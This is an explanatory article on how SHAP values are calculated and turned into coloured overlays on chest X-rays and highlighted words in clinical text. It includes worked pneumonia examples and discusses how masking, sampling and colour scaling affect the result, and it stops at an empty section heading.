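# SHAP highlighting of medical images and clinical text for clinicians

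## What is a SHAP value and how is it calculated?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, explains individual predictions made by a machine-learning model. It divides a prediction among the parts of the input and gives each part a number, which is positive if the part raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to share a group's earnings among its members. Developers of clinical software now apply SHAP to scans, patient notes and tables of test results, and they often show the numbers as colour over the image or behind the words.

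A model may label a chest X-ray "pneumonia, 80%" without giving a reason. A shadow in one lung, the word "fever" in the referral letter, or a mark on the film that has nothing to do with the patient may have influenced the prediction. SHAP addresses this problem in the hope that clinicians who know what influenced the prediction can better judge how far to trust it.

SHAP explains a single prediction by giving each part of the input (each "feature") a number for its contribution to that prediction. This kind of explanation is called a *feature attribution*. SHAP is also a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning that it is produced after the model has been trained and does not change the model. For example, *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the probability of a potentially malignant mouth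 lesion from photographs and a yes/no questionnaire. The researchers ran SHAP on the finished network, so the explanations had no influence on what it had learned.

Many of the coloured scans in the medical literature come from a different method, Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It was proposed for convolutional neural networks, which are image models that compute a stack of small maps, each marking where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses gradients to measure how sensitive the score for one diagnosis is to each map in a late layer. It then adds up the maps, weighted by those sensitivities, and keeps only the positive values. It does not use Shapley values, its numbers do not add up to the prediction, and it leaves out evidence against the diagnosis.

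A *written explanation* gives reasons in sentences, such as "consolidation in the right lower lobe, with fever, favours pneumonia". It may come from a person, a template or a language model, and it need not reflect the calculations of the model it explains.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

Suppose the pneumonia model has only three features, and a developer can run it with any of them missing. The features are lung region A, lung region B, and the referral word "fever" (C). The outputs below are invented probabilities of pneumonia.

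| Features present | Model's output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

The 0.10 in the top row is the *base value*, the model's output when every feature counts as absent. Real tools often use an average for this. You et al., for example, define it as the mean prediction over a background sample drawn from their training data. Every number below depends on what "absent" means, which is hard to define for a patch of lung. With all three features present the output is 0.80, so the features must account for a rise of 0.70.

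One way to measure region A's effect is to delete it and run the model again. The output drops from 0.80 to 0.25, a loss of 0.55. Deleting only B lowers the output by 0.25, and deleting only C lowers it by 0.20. These losses add up to 1.00, which is more than the total rise they are supposed to explain. Adding each feature by itself to the empty input raises the output by 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.05 for C. These gains add up to only 0.45, which leaves a good part of the rise unexplained.

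The features interact. Region A contributes more to this model's output when region B and "fever" are already present. Removing each feature in turn from the full input counts that joint effect several times, while adding each feature alone to an empty input misses it.

### The Shapley formula

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where any group of players can earn some amount together and the problem is to decide how much each player should get. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described his solution as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random". *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, illustrates this with players entering a room one at a time, in random order. Each player gets credit for the change in the group's earnings when they enter. A player's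 Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders of entry.

To explain a prediction, the features take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the earnings. The formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

and its symbols mean the following:

- $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, the number the formula produces.
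- $N$ is the set of all the features, and $n$ is how many there are.
- $S$ is any group of features that leaves $i$ out, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it.
- $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, so the square bracket holds what feature $i$ adds when it joins $S$.
- The exclamation mark is the factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come in before $i$.
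- The large sigma is an instruction to add up the results for every possible $S$.

Three features can come in six orders. The table gives what each feature adds in each of them.

| Order of entry | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B, C, A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C, A, B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
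| C, B, A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.117 |

In the second row, region A is added first and raises the output from 0.10 to 0.40. "Fever" is added next and raises it to 0.55, a gain of 0.15. Region B is added last and raises it to 0.80, a gain of 0.25. The averages in the bottom row are the SHAP values, and apart from rounding they add up to 0.70.

The formula gives the same values with less repetition because it handles each group once and uses the fraction to account for how many orders share it. For region A, the groups are the empty one (weight 1/3), B alone (1/6), C alone (1/6), and B with C (1/3). Its value is therefore 0.30/3 + 0.40/6 + 0.40/6 + 0.55/3, which is again 0.417. A clinician could read the result as a rise from 10% to 80%, of which region A accounts for about 42 percentage points, region B for about 17, and the word "fever" for about 12.

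### The properties that single it out

There are other ways to split the 0.70, but a theorem supports this one. *Shapley values*, a University of Washington lecture by Covert and Lee (2022), sets out the theorem in terms of four properties.

*Efficiency* means that the values add up to the full output minus the base value. *Symmetry* means that two features get equal values if they add the same amount to every group. The *null player* property means that a feature that never changes the output gets a value of zero. If the word "fever" had made no difference in any row of the first table, its SHAP value would be 0. *Additivity* means that when a developer adds two models' outputs together, each feature's value in the combined model is the sum of its values in the two models. Molnar's example is a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. A developer can calculate SHAP values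 for each tree and average them.

Shapley's rule is the only rule with all four properties, so given the eight outputs in the first table, only one way of splitting the rise has all four. The theorem does not establish whether those eight outputs were the right ones to collect, and much of the later argument about SHAP is about that question.

Linear models don't need this averaging. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are present. If the developer fills in absent features from the data without regard to the features still present, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the patient's value minus the average value. Most image and language models are far from linear, so the averaging matters for them.

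### What Lundberg and Lee added

Shapley values were used in statistics and machine learning well before 2017. Covert and Lee list uses from 2001, 2009 and 2016. Lundberg and Lee mostly contributed a way of seeing several competing explanation methods as attempts at the same thing, along with faster ways to do it.

Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a base value plus one fixed number for every feature that is present. Three of the six already used Shapley values. The others were LIME, which fits a small linear model to the original model's behaviour around one input, and two methods that pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation). Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. Local accuracy, which is the same as efficiency, requires the numbers to add up to the model's actual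 output. Missingness gives zero to a feature that the input lacks. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's number must not go down. They proved that for any given way of removing features, only the Shapley values satisfy all three, so LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, as people then used them, could break local accuracy, consistency or both.

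The paper also includes a small study with people. Crowd workers learned about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has fever or cough but not both, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. If "absent" means not having the symptom, the Shapley answer is 1 each, because whichever symptom comes first adds 5, the second takes away 3, and each symptom's average over the two orders is 1. The paper gives the most common answer among 30 people for this task, and among 52 people for a task about dividing a cash prize. In both tasks, Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

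This evidence seems too limited to rely on heavily. The participants knew the whole rule, which had two or three inputs, whereas a clinician looking at a coloured X-ray doesn't know the model's rule. Agreement with people's sense of fairness is also closer to plausibility (how convincing an explanation looks) than to faithfulness (how well it reflects what the model used).

### Approximating the values

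The example needed eight runs of the model because three features have 2³ = 8 subsets. Each additional feature doubles the number of runs, so an exact calculation with $n$ features takes $2^n$ runs. That is about a million runs for 20 features and about a billion for 30. At a hundredth of a second per run, the calculation for one patient would take roughly three hours with 20 features and four months with 30. Covert and Lee put the practical limit at around 20 features. An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, so developers usually group them into patches, and even then they estimate the SHAP values instead of calculating them exactly.

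Permutation sampling is the more direct way to estimate. Instead of going through every order of entry, a program draws some orders at random and averages over those. Molnar describes a version by the researchers Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which works on one feature at a time:

1. Draw a random order of the features, and draw another case at random from the data.
2. Build a hybrid input. Features that come before the chosen one in the order, and the chosen feature itself, keep the patient's values. The rest take the other case's values.
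3. Build a second hybrid that is identical except that the chosen feature also takes the other case's value.
4. Run the model on both hybrids and record the difference.
5. Repeat many times and average the differences.

More repetitions make the estimate steadier and the wait longer, and Molnar knows of no good rule of thumb for how many are enough.

The three-feature example illustrates the error. Suppose a program draws only two orders and credits all the features along each one. If it draws the first and fourth rows of the table, it estimates 0.425 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.125 for C, which is close. If it draws the first and second rows, it estimates 0.30, 0.225 and 0.175, which cuts region A's credit by more than a quarter. Both sets add up to 0.70, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate. A second run on the same patient may also shade the picture a little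 differently.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values together by regression. It runs the model on a selection of subsets. Then it looks for the base value and the one number per feature that best reproduce the outputs when added up, where "best" means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. The weights are what make the answer come out as Shapley values. A subset $S$ gets

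$$\text{weight}(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of different subsets of that size. The formula makes the weight infinite for the empty subset and for the full one. In practice this means that the fit has to match those two outputs exactly, 0.10 and 0.80 in the example.

With three features, the other six subsets all have the same weight, 1/3, and the regression is simple enough to do by hand. The SHAP values must add up to 0.70, so the output for two features also gives an estimate for the third. For example, regions A and B together account for 0.50 of the rise, which leaves 0.20 for "fever". Each feature therefore has two estimates, one from entering first and one from entering last. Region A has 0.30 and 0.55, region B has 0.10 and 0.25, and "fever" has 0.05 and 0.20. The midpoints are 0.425, 0.175 and 0.125. They add up to 0.725, which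 is 0.025 too much, so the least-squares solution subtracts a third of the excess from each. The results are 0.417, 0.167 and 0.117, the same as before.

With more features, the weights become very uneven. At 15 features, a subset with one feature present has more than 1,700 times the weight of a subset with seven. Runs with a single feature present or missing get more weight because they isolate what that feature does, while a run with half the features present mixes many effects. KernelSHAP therefore draws subsets in proportion to their weights.

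Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of its 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than permutation sampling for similar accuracy, and LIME sometimes converged on clearly different values. Decision trees on small tables are an easy case, though, and the same paper used 50,000 samples for a picture of a single handwritten digit.

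Faster methods take advantage of how a particular kind of model works. TreeSHAP does this for decision trees. Deep SHAP passes contributions back through a neural network layer by layer, but it treats some nonlinear parts of the network as linear. FastSHAP trains a second network to produce the values in one step. "SHAP" in a medical paper can refer to any of these methods, so two papers may report SHAP values that were calculated quite differently.

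### Probability or log-odds

So far the shares have been in probability, where an efficient split is easy to read as percentage points that add up. Many models, however, calculate in log-odds and convert to a probability only at the end. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, 0.80 has 1.39, and 0.10 has −2.20. Developers can apply SHAP before or after the conversion. You et al. explained the probability. Common software for tree models explains the log-odds, which has confused people from early on. In 2018 a user of the SHAP software, asstergi (2018), in *Output value in binary classification task is outside [0, 1] range*, asked how to interpret a chart for a yes/no prediction in which both the base value and the output were impossible as probabilities,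 and was told that they were log-odds.

In the pneumonia example, the choice of unit makes little difference. Converting all eight outputs to log-odds and repeating the calculation gives region A a value of 2.05, region B 0.91 and "fever" 0.63. These add up to 3.58, the distance from −2.20 to 1.39. The ranking is unchanged, and region A's share of the total falls only from 60% to 57%.

In other cases, the choice between log-odds and probability can matter a great deal. SHAP's documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses an artificial model in which one condition adds 1 to the log-odds and a rarer condition adds 100. For a case that meets neither, the SHAP values in log-odds are −0.5 for the first feature and −6.0 for the second, so the second looks about twelve times as important. In probability they are −0.113 and −0.027, so the first looks about four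 times as important. The ranking reverses because, near 0 and 1, even a large change in log-odds barely changes the probability. Going from 98% to 99.99% takes an increase of 5.3 in log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% takes only 0.4. The example is extreme by design, but clinical models do make predictions near 0 and 1, where the ranking of features may depend on the unit.

Log-odds are also hard to use, even for people with training. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues describe a change that multiplies a person's odds by five, which adds 1.61 to their log-odds. This raises a 10% risk to about 36%, but it raises a 25% risk to about 62%, crossing the 50% line that separates low risk from high. They also ran a study with 36 participants, in which skilled people could not reliably reproduce the behaviour of small models from weights in log-odds,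 and did much better with weights on a probability scale. The study was about model weights and credit-style risk scores, so it is only indirect evidence about clinicians and SHAP charts, although the arithmetic is the same.

A single SHAP value in log-odds has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. Adding region A's 2.05 to the base value raises the probability from 10% to about 46%, a gain of 36 points. Subtracting the same 2.05 from the final output lowers the probability from 80% to about 34%, a loss of 46 points. Log-odds are useful to developers because evidence adds up more naturally on that scale. But a clinician who sees a bar of length 0.4 with no unit cannot tell whether it means 40 percentage points or 0.4 in log-odds, which is about 10 points for a patient near even odds.

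## How do SHAP values become a coloured overlay on a medical image?

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray an 80% probability of pneumonia, and a developer wants to show a radiologist which parts of the X-ray raised that probability. The model's input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The developer has to decide what counts as a feature, what to put in place of an absent feature, which algorithm will estimate the SHAP values, and how to turn them into colour. Each decision can change the overlay, and a radiologist who sees only the overlay usually can't tell what the developer chose.

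### Pixels, superpixels and blocks

The film has 50,176 pixels, far too many to calculate SHAP values exactly. Changing a single pixel also rarely moves the prediction. Many tools therefore work with larger pieces of the image.

A *superpixel* is a patch of neighbouring pixels that the software treats as one feature. A segmentation algorithm usually outlines the patches before the explanation starts, following differences in brightness or colour. With 15 superpixels, an exact calculation takes 32,768 runs, which is slow but possible. However, the patches are fixed, and *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a method like LIME cannot refine them if the segmentation was poor. If one superpixel covers both the edge of the heart and a shadow next to it, the explanation can't separate them.

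The alternative is a grid of rectangular blocks drawn without regard to the anatomy, so a block's edge may run through the middle of a lesion. But the software can cut any block in half again for more detail, and SHAP's standard image tool relies on this.

### What goes in the place of a hidden patch

An image model needs a complete image, so the software can't leave a patch out. It has to replace the patch with something else, which is called *masking*. The image tool in SHAP's software library offers a fixed value, a blur and two kinds of inpainting, each of which changes a scan differently.

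A fixed value is often a uniform grey. Healthy lung is mostly air, so it looks dark on an X-ray, with a brightness of perhaps 50, while pneumonia is paler, perhaps 200. A grey patch of 128 over the pneumonia removes only about half of its contrast with healthy lung. The same patch over healthy lung makes the lung paler, so the model may react as if there were disease there. Healthy lung would then get a negative SHAP value partly because the grey looked more like disease than the tissue it replaced. A black patch inside the chest may instead resemble air where there shouldn't be any.

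Blurring replaces each hidden pixel with an average of the pixels around it. SHAP's worked example, *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, uses a blur window of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 pixels in all. If the blur is a plain average and healthy lung has a brightness of 50, a nodule of 10 by 10 pixels with a brightness of 200 raises the average by less than one level, so it practically disappears. An area of pneumonia of the same brightness but 100 by 100 pixels has a blurred brightness of about 142 at its centre, which is still much paler than healthy lung. The model may therefore continue to detect pneumonia that the software was meant to hide, and the SHAP value of that area will then be too low.

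Inpainting fills the hole from the tissue around it. The Telea algorithm, which the image-processing library OpenIMAJ also includes, calculates each missing pixel from its neighbours. If the hole covers a small nodule in clear lung, inpainting fills it with clear lung, and the model receives a film that looks healthy. This may be close to the comparison a radiologist has in mind, which is the same patient without the nodule. But the film is invented, and nobody has checked that the patient's lung would have looked like that.

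If the hole covers only half of a lesion, the filling may come from the other half and restore what the software was trying to hide. Suppose either half is enough to raise the output from 0.10 to 0.80. Hiding only one half then doesn't change the output. The Shapley average handles this better than a simple deletion test, because each half gets 0.70 when it is added first and nothing when it is added last, or 0.35 on average. Pyheal's developers write on GitHub that the software, an open-source version of the Telea algorithm, works well for narrow holes, but that blurring and stretching become visible in larger holes and in textured images. SHAP needs many images in which most of the film is missing, and lungs have plenty of texture.

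The remaining approach uses a *background set*, a collection of other images that stand for "absent". It replaces a patch of this patient's lung with the same patch from other patients' films. The replacement shows real tissue, but it may not line up because people's hearts and ribs differ in size and position. The choice of patients also changes what the prediction is compared with. If the model's average output on a background of healthy films is 0.10, the SHAP values for this patient's prediction of 0.80 have to add up to 0.70. If the background consists of patients admitted with a cough and the average output is 0.50, the SHAP values for the same X-ray, model and prediction have to add up to 0.30.

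### Estimating a value for every pixel

The SHAP library has two neural-network estimators that use background sets and can give every pixel its own value. Both need access to the network's internals.

DeepExplainer is the SHAP library's version of Deep SHAP, which passes contributions back through the model's layers. According to the documentation, it compares the patient's image with many background images and averages the results. In the source code, the developers describe 100 background images as enough for a good estimate of the model's average output and 1,000 as enough for a very good one. The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so using ten times as many images cuts the error to about a third but takes much longer.

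GradientExplainer uses a method called *expected gradients*. It starts from a background film and blends it gradually into the patient's film. At points along the way it measures the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The value of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \text{average of}\;\; (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)$$

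where $x$ is the patient's film, $x'$ is a randomly chosen background film, $f$ is the model's output, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the blend has gone. The fraction is the gradient at that blend. A pixel gets a large value if it differs a lot from the background and if the output is sensitive to it along the way.

This is related to the Shapley value but isn't quite the same. SHAP's documentation acknowledges the difference for integrated gradients, the older method behind it. Suppose a model's output is the first pixel's brightness squared times the second pixel's brightness, and both pixels go from 0 in the background to 1 in the patient. The output is 1 if both pixels are present and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley formula gives each pixel 0.5. Along the blend, the gradient is 2α² for the first pixel and α² for the second. Their averages are 2/3 and 1/3,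 which also add up to 1 but give the first pixel twice as much credit as the second.

Both estimators explain the difference between the model's output on this film and its output on a reference. By contrast, *Saliency Maps*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, groups Grad-CAM with the gradient-only methods, which measure how the prediction would respond to small changes in the image. An area can contribute a lot to the difference between the two outputs and yet have a gradient near zero, for example because the model is already certain.

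GradientExplainer can also compute SHAP values for a layer inside the network instead of for the pixels. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* does this for the seventh layer of an image model, then adds optional smoothing. Inner layers often have a coarser grid than the image, so the shape of a smooth patch of colour on a scan may come from the grid rather than the lesion.

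### Splitting the film in halves

The Partition explainer only needs to run the model on masked images, so it works with any image model without access to the network's internals. There are too many possible subsets of features to test them all, so it restricts which features may enter a subset together.

The explainer cuts the film in half and runs the model with only one half visible, then with only the other. Each half's credit is the average of what it adds to the model's output when it is revealed first and when it is revealed last. The explainer then splits each half in the same way and continues with smaller and smaller rectangles.

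The results are *Owen values*, which are Shapley values for features that belong to groups. While the explainer divides credit within one group, every other group must be entirely present or entirely absent. The software and most papers use the name Owen values, but a contributor to the SHAP project has argued on GitHub that the correct name is *Winter values*, because the explainer uses groups within groups and Owen values have only one level of grouping.

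The pneumonia example from the previous section has two lung regions, A and B, and the word "fever", C. Suppose a developer groups A and B because they are both parts of the image. The outputs were 0.10 with nothing present, 0.60 with A and B, 0.15 with "fever" alone, and 0.80 with everything. The calculation goes like this:

1. The image as a whole adds 0.50 if it enters first and 0.65 if it enters after "fever". Its credit is the average, 0.575. "Fever" adds 0.05 if it enters first and 0.20 if it enters last, so it gets 0.125.
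2. Without "fever", region A adds 0.30 before B and 0.40 after B, an average of 0.35. With "fever" present, it adds 0.40 before B and 0.55 after B, an average of 0.475. Its Owen value is halfway between the averages, 0.4125.
3. Without "fever", region B adds 0.10 before A and 0.20 after A. With "fever" present, it adds 0.10 and 0.25. Its Owen value is 0.1625.

The three values add up to 0.70, as before. The ordinary SHAP values were 0.417, 0.167 and 0.117, so grouping makes little difference here. Grouping removes the two orders in which "fever" enters between A and B and averages over the remaining four. It also guarantees that the combined value of A and B equals the value the image would have as a single feature, 0.575.

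Rashid and colleagues write the rule for repeated halving as

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

Here $T$ is the region the explainer is splitting, $T_1$ is the half that contains pixel $i$, and $T_2$ is the other half. $Q$ is everything outside $T$ that is currently visible. The formula averages the credit $T_1$ gets when $T_2$ is hidden and when $T_2$ is visible. When the explainer stops splitting, it divides the change in output that the last region causes equally among that region's pixels.

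With 16 equal blocks, an exact Shapley calculation needs 65,536 runs of the model. Repeated halving needs 172, including one run with the film fully visible and one with it fully hidden. But the number of runs for repeated halving roughly quadruples each time the number of blocks doubles. Treating each of the 50,176 pixels separately would still take more than a billion runs, so the developer has to set a limit.

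### How many runs to allow

*Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, by the developers of SHAP, recommends 300 to 500 runs per image to get enough detail. Its quick example used 100 runs with inpainting and took 10 seconds for two photographs. Its fine example used 5,000 runs with blur, which the developers describe as much faster than inpainting, and took only 17 seconds. A developer might therefore choose a filling that suits the scan less well because it is faster.

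A little arithmetic shows what these numbers mean for the X-ray. If the explainer split the film evenly, it would manage the following:

| Runs allowed | Blocks | Size of each block in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 56 × 112 |
| 500 | 16 | 56 × 56 |
| 5,000 | 64 | 28 × 28 |

A block of 56 by 56 pixels is a quarter as wide as the film. If a nodule of 10 by 10 pixels is the only thing in the block that affects the model's output, the overlay spreads its credit over an area about 31 times as large. A radiologist might think the model had used the whole area.

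In practice the explainer splits the image unevenly. In an older copy of SHAP's source file, *_partition.py*, it always splits the region with the largest effect on the output first, after allowing for the region's weight in the average. Areas with large effects are therefore divided into much smaller blocks than the rest of the image. When the runs are used up, the remaining credit stays on whole regions. SHAP's *Partition explainer* justifies this by saying that it makes sense to give credit to a connected chunk of an image.

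This strategy can miss parts of the image whose effects cancel out. Suppose one side of a block adds 0.20 to the probability of pneumonia and the other side subtracts 0.20, whatever else is visible. The block has no overall effect, so the explainer puts it last in the queue and may never split it. If it doesn't, the block appears uncoloured, just like one the model ignores. More runs would eventually separate the two sides, but the radiologist couldn't tell from the picture that they were needed.

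### Fitting the pieces to the image

ShapBPT, the method that Rashid and colleagues propose, keeps the halving rule but changes where the cuts go. Before running the model on any masked image, it builds a tree of regions from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region. The software repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance between them, until the whole image is one region. The distance is

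$$\text{colour range}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

with each quantity measured on the merged region. (For a colour image, the squared ranges of the three colour channels are added together.) Suppose a merger of two patches of lung would have a brightness range of 10, while a merger of lung and heart would have a range of 100. If area and perimeter are equal, the distance between lung and heart is 100 times as large, so the patches of lung merge first. The explainer then works down from the top of the tree, and its cuts tend to follow visible edges.

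The researchers ran seven computer experiments on photographs of objects and animals, on faces and on defective hazelnuts, using several kinds of model. They compared ShapBPT with SHAP's rectangular splitting, LIME, Grad-CAM and other methods, with up to 14 versions in one experiment. They added or removed pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the model's output changed. They also measured how well the most important pixels overlapped with an outline of the object.

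ShapBPT had the best results overall, and with only 100 runs it did better than most of the other methods. But on 574 photographs and a standard convolutional network, rectangular splitting was slightly better when the researchers added pixels in order of importance, and Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines about as well as ShapBPT did. ShapBPT's advantage was clearer for one of the vision transformers, a newer type of image model that copes well when part of an object is hidden. Such models are hard to explain by masking, because hiding one patch may barely change the output. According to Rashid and colleagues, the other methods coloured a lot of background for that transformer.

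I would not read too much into the overlap scores, because a model can recognise a dog from its collar or the grass around it, and an accurate explanation would then overlap poorly with the dog's outline. Rashid and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with an artificial model whose output was simply the visible proportion of the object. ShapBPT beat rectangular splitting at every number of model runs they compared, and rectangular splitting needed many more runs to match it. But this is the ideal case for a method that follows outlines, since the outline was all that the model used.

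They also asked 20 graduate students to rank four heat maps for each of four photographs by how much each map helped them understand the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and rectangular splitting in 6%. ShapBPT differed clearly from rectangular splitting, but its differences from Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) did not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The students said they liked the crisp edges and lack of noise, which is a judgement about plausibility, not faithfulness.

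None of these experiments used medical images, and the benefit may be smaller on X-rays. In a test on 100 photographs, removing the colour term from the distance formula lowered the best overlap score by 24%, so the method depends heavily on visible contrast. An X-ray has only shades of grey, and early pneumonia often has no sharp border. Crisp edges could also mislead, because ShapBPT takes its possible outlines from the image before it runs the model. An overlay that exactly follows a lesion's border therefore doesn't show that the model detected that border.

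### From numbers to colour

The developer now has a SHAP value for every pixel, either calculated for that pixel or an equal share of its region's value. The following description of the drawing function is based on a copy of SHAP's code hosted by Snyk, a software-security company. Newer releases may differ; for example, developers can now supply their own colour scale for the image plot, according to SHAP's current documentation.

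The function first adds up each pixel's SHAP values across the colour channels, because many models take an X-ray as three identical layers for red, green and blue. If a pixel's three values are 0.002, 0.001 and −0.001, the function draws 0.002. Evidence for and against pneumonia within one pixel can therefore cancel out.

Next the function draws a grey copy of the film at 15% opacity. On a white page, this turns black into a very light grey, leaving only 15% of the film's original contrast. The function also puts the original next to the overlay. A radiologist would need the original because faint findings would be almost invisible in the copy.

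On the overlay, positive values are red, negative values are blue, and values near zero are transparent. Colour on an empty-looking area isn't necessarily an error. In *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, a 2021 experiment with DeepExplainer and handwritten digits, the blank middle of a zero was important for recognising it as a zero. Similarly, a clear patch of lung on an X-ray may be blue on a pneumonia overlay because nothing is there. Each overlay refers to one diagnosis, so the same patch could be red on an overlay for "no abnormality".

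The function sets the strength of the colour using a limit calculated from the values themselves. It ignores their signs, finds the 99.9th percentile (the number that 99.9% of the values do not exceed), and gives full colour to everything at or beyond it. For a single overlay of the X-ray, about 50 pixels lie above the limit. This method prevents a few extreme pixels from making everything else look pale, but it can work badly if the important area is very small. If all the credit belongs to a spot of 36 pixels, the limit falls among the tiny values in the rest of the film, and some of that noise also gets full colour.

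Because the limit adapts to the picture, the same colour can represent different SHAP values in different pictures. Suppose the developer uses SHAP to explain two films, each divided into 16 equal blocks, and only three blocks in each film have any effect. In film 1, those three blocks raise the predicted probability of pneumonia from 10% to 80%. In film 2, they raise it from 10% to just under 10.2%.

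| Block | SHAP value, film 1 | SHAP value, film 2 | Colour strength, separate pictures | Colour strength of film 2, same picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower right lung | 0.40 | 0.001 | 100% for both | 0.25% |
| Middle right lung | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 50% for both | 0.13% |
| Edge of the heart | 0.10 | 0.00025 | 25% for both | 0.06% |

If the developer draws the films separately, the overlays have exactly the same colours, even though a bright red patch stands for 40 percentage points in film 1 and a tenth of a percentage point in film 2. If the developer draws both films with one command, the function calculates one limit for all of them, and film 2 looks blank. The same problem occurred in the experiment with digits, where the colour scales of two pictures of a "2" differed by a factor of about ten, while images in one plot shared a scale.

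The function prints a colour bar with numbers, but these are values per pixel. Each block in the table has 3,136 pixels, so the bar would show the lower right lung's 0.40 as about 0.00013. A radiologist can't convert that to 40 percentage points without knowing the size of the block. Area also matters when comparing regions within one film. A block a quarter of that size with a SHAP value of 0.10 would be the same red, because its value per pixel is the same, although it contributed only a quarter as much.

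Other software draws the same SHAP values differently. ShapBPT's *Source code for shap_bpt.shap_bpt* also sets the limit at the 99.9th percentile, but it makes values near zero white instead of transparent, and the whole colour layer is 80% opaque. The grey copy underneath is 50% opaque, so only about 10% of the film's contrast shows through. A hospital that switched programs would see its overlays change even if the SHAP values stayed the same.

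## How do SHAP values become highlighted words in a clinical text?

A radiology report is already divided into words, so a developer doesn't need superpixels to explain a text model. The developer still has to make choices about masking, model runs and colour, but these differ from the choices for images.

### Hiding a word

The software first splits the text into *tokens*, the units the language model processes. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. "Lung" is usually one token, while "pneumothorax" (air that has leaked into the space around a lung) may be several. Each token is a feature and can get its own SHAP value.

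SHAP's text masker hides a token by replacing it with the model's *mask token*, a special symbol for a missing word. If the model has no mask token, the masker uses three dots, according to SHAP's documentation. For example, if the masker hides "No" in "No pneumothorax", such a model receives three dots followed by "pneumothorax". The masker can also replace a whole run of hidden tokens with one mask token.

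Neither the three dots nor the mask token is a neutral replacement for a word. Three dots can suggest an omission in ordinary writing, and a classifier trained on complete reports may rarely have processed a mask token. The masker also supplies only one masked version of each text, so SHAP doesn't average over other patients' reports as it can over a background set of images. The base value is therefore the model's output for a single, unusual document with every word masked.

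The base value can vary from one text to the next. SHAP's *text plot*, a page of worked examples, explains one model's predictions of whether four film reviews are positive. Three of the reviews have base values of about −2.2 in log-odds, or a 10% probability of "positive". The longest has a base value of −0.72, or 33%, probably because masking a longer review leaves a longer row of mask tokens.

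### Why long texts come in blocks

One of the four reviews has 148 tokens. Calculating its Shapley values exactly would take 2¹⁴⁸ runs of the model, a 45-digit number. The Partition explainer, which calculates Owen values as it does for images, needs far fewer. But even if it splits the text evenly each time, it needs about 22,000 runs for this review and about nine million for a set of notes with 3,000 tokens.

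Developers therefore often allow fewer model runs than the text has tokens. The explainer splits the text roughly along its structure. As with images, a stretch it never splits keeps a single SHAP value, and the plot shows it as one block.

Blocks can also form because tokens have a strong joint effect. By default, the plotting function merges neighbouring tokens if their separate effects are less than 1% of their joint effect. For example, it merges two word fragments with a joint effect of 2.0 only if their separate effects are below 0.02. A reader can't tell from the plot whether a block's words have a strong joint effect or the software stopped splitting them.

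### A film review, line by line

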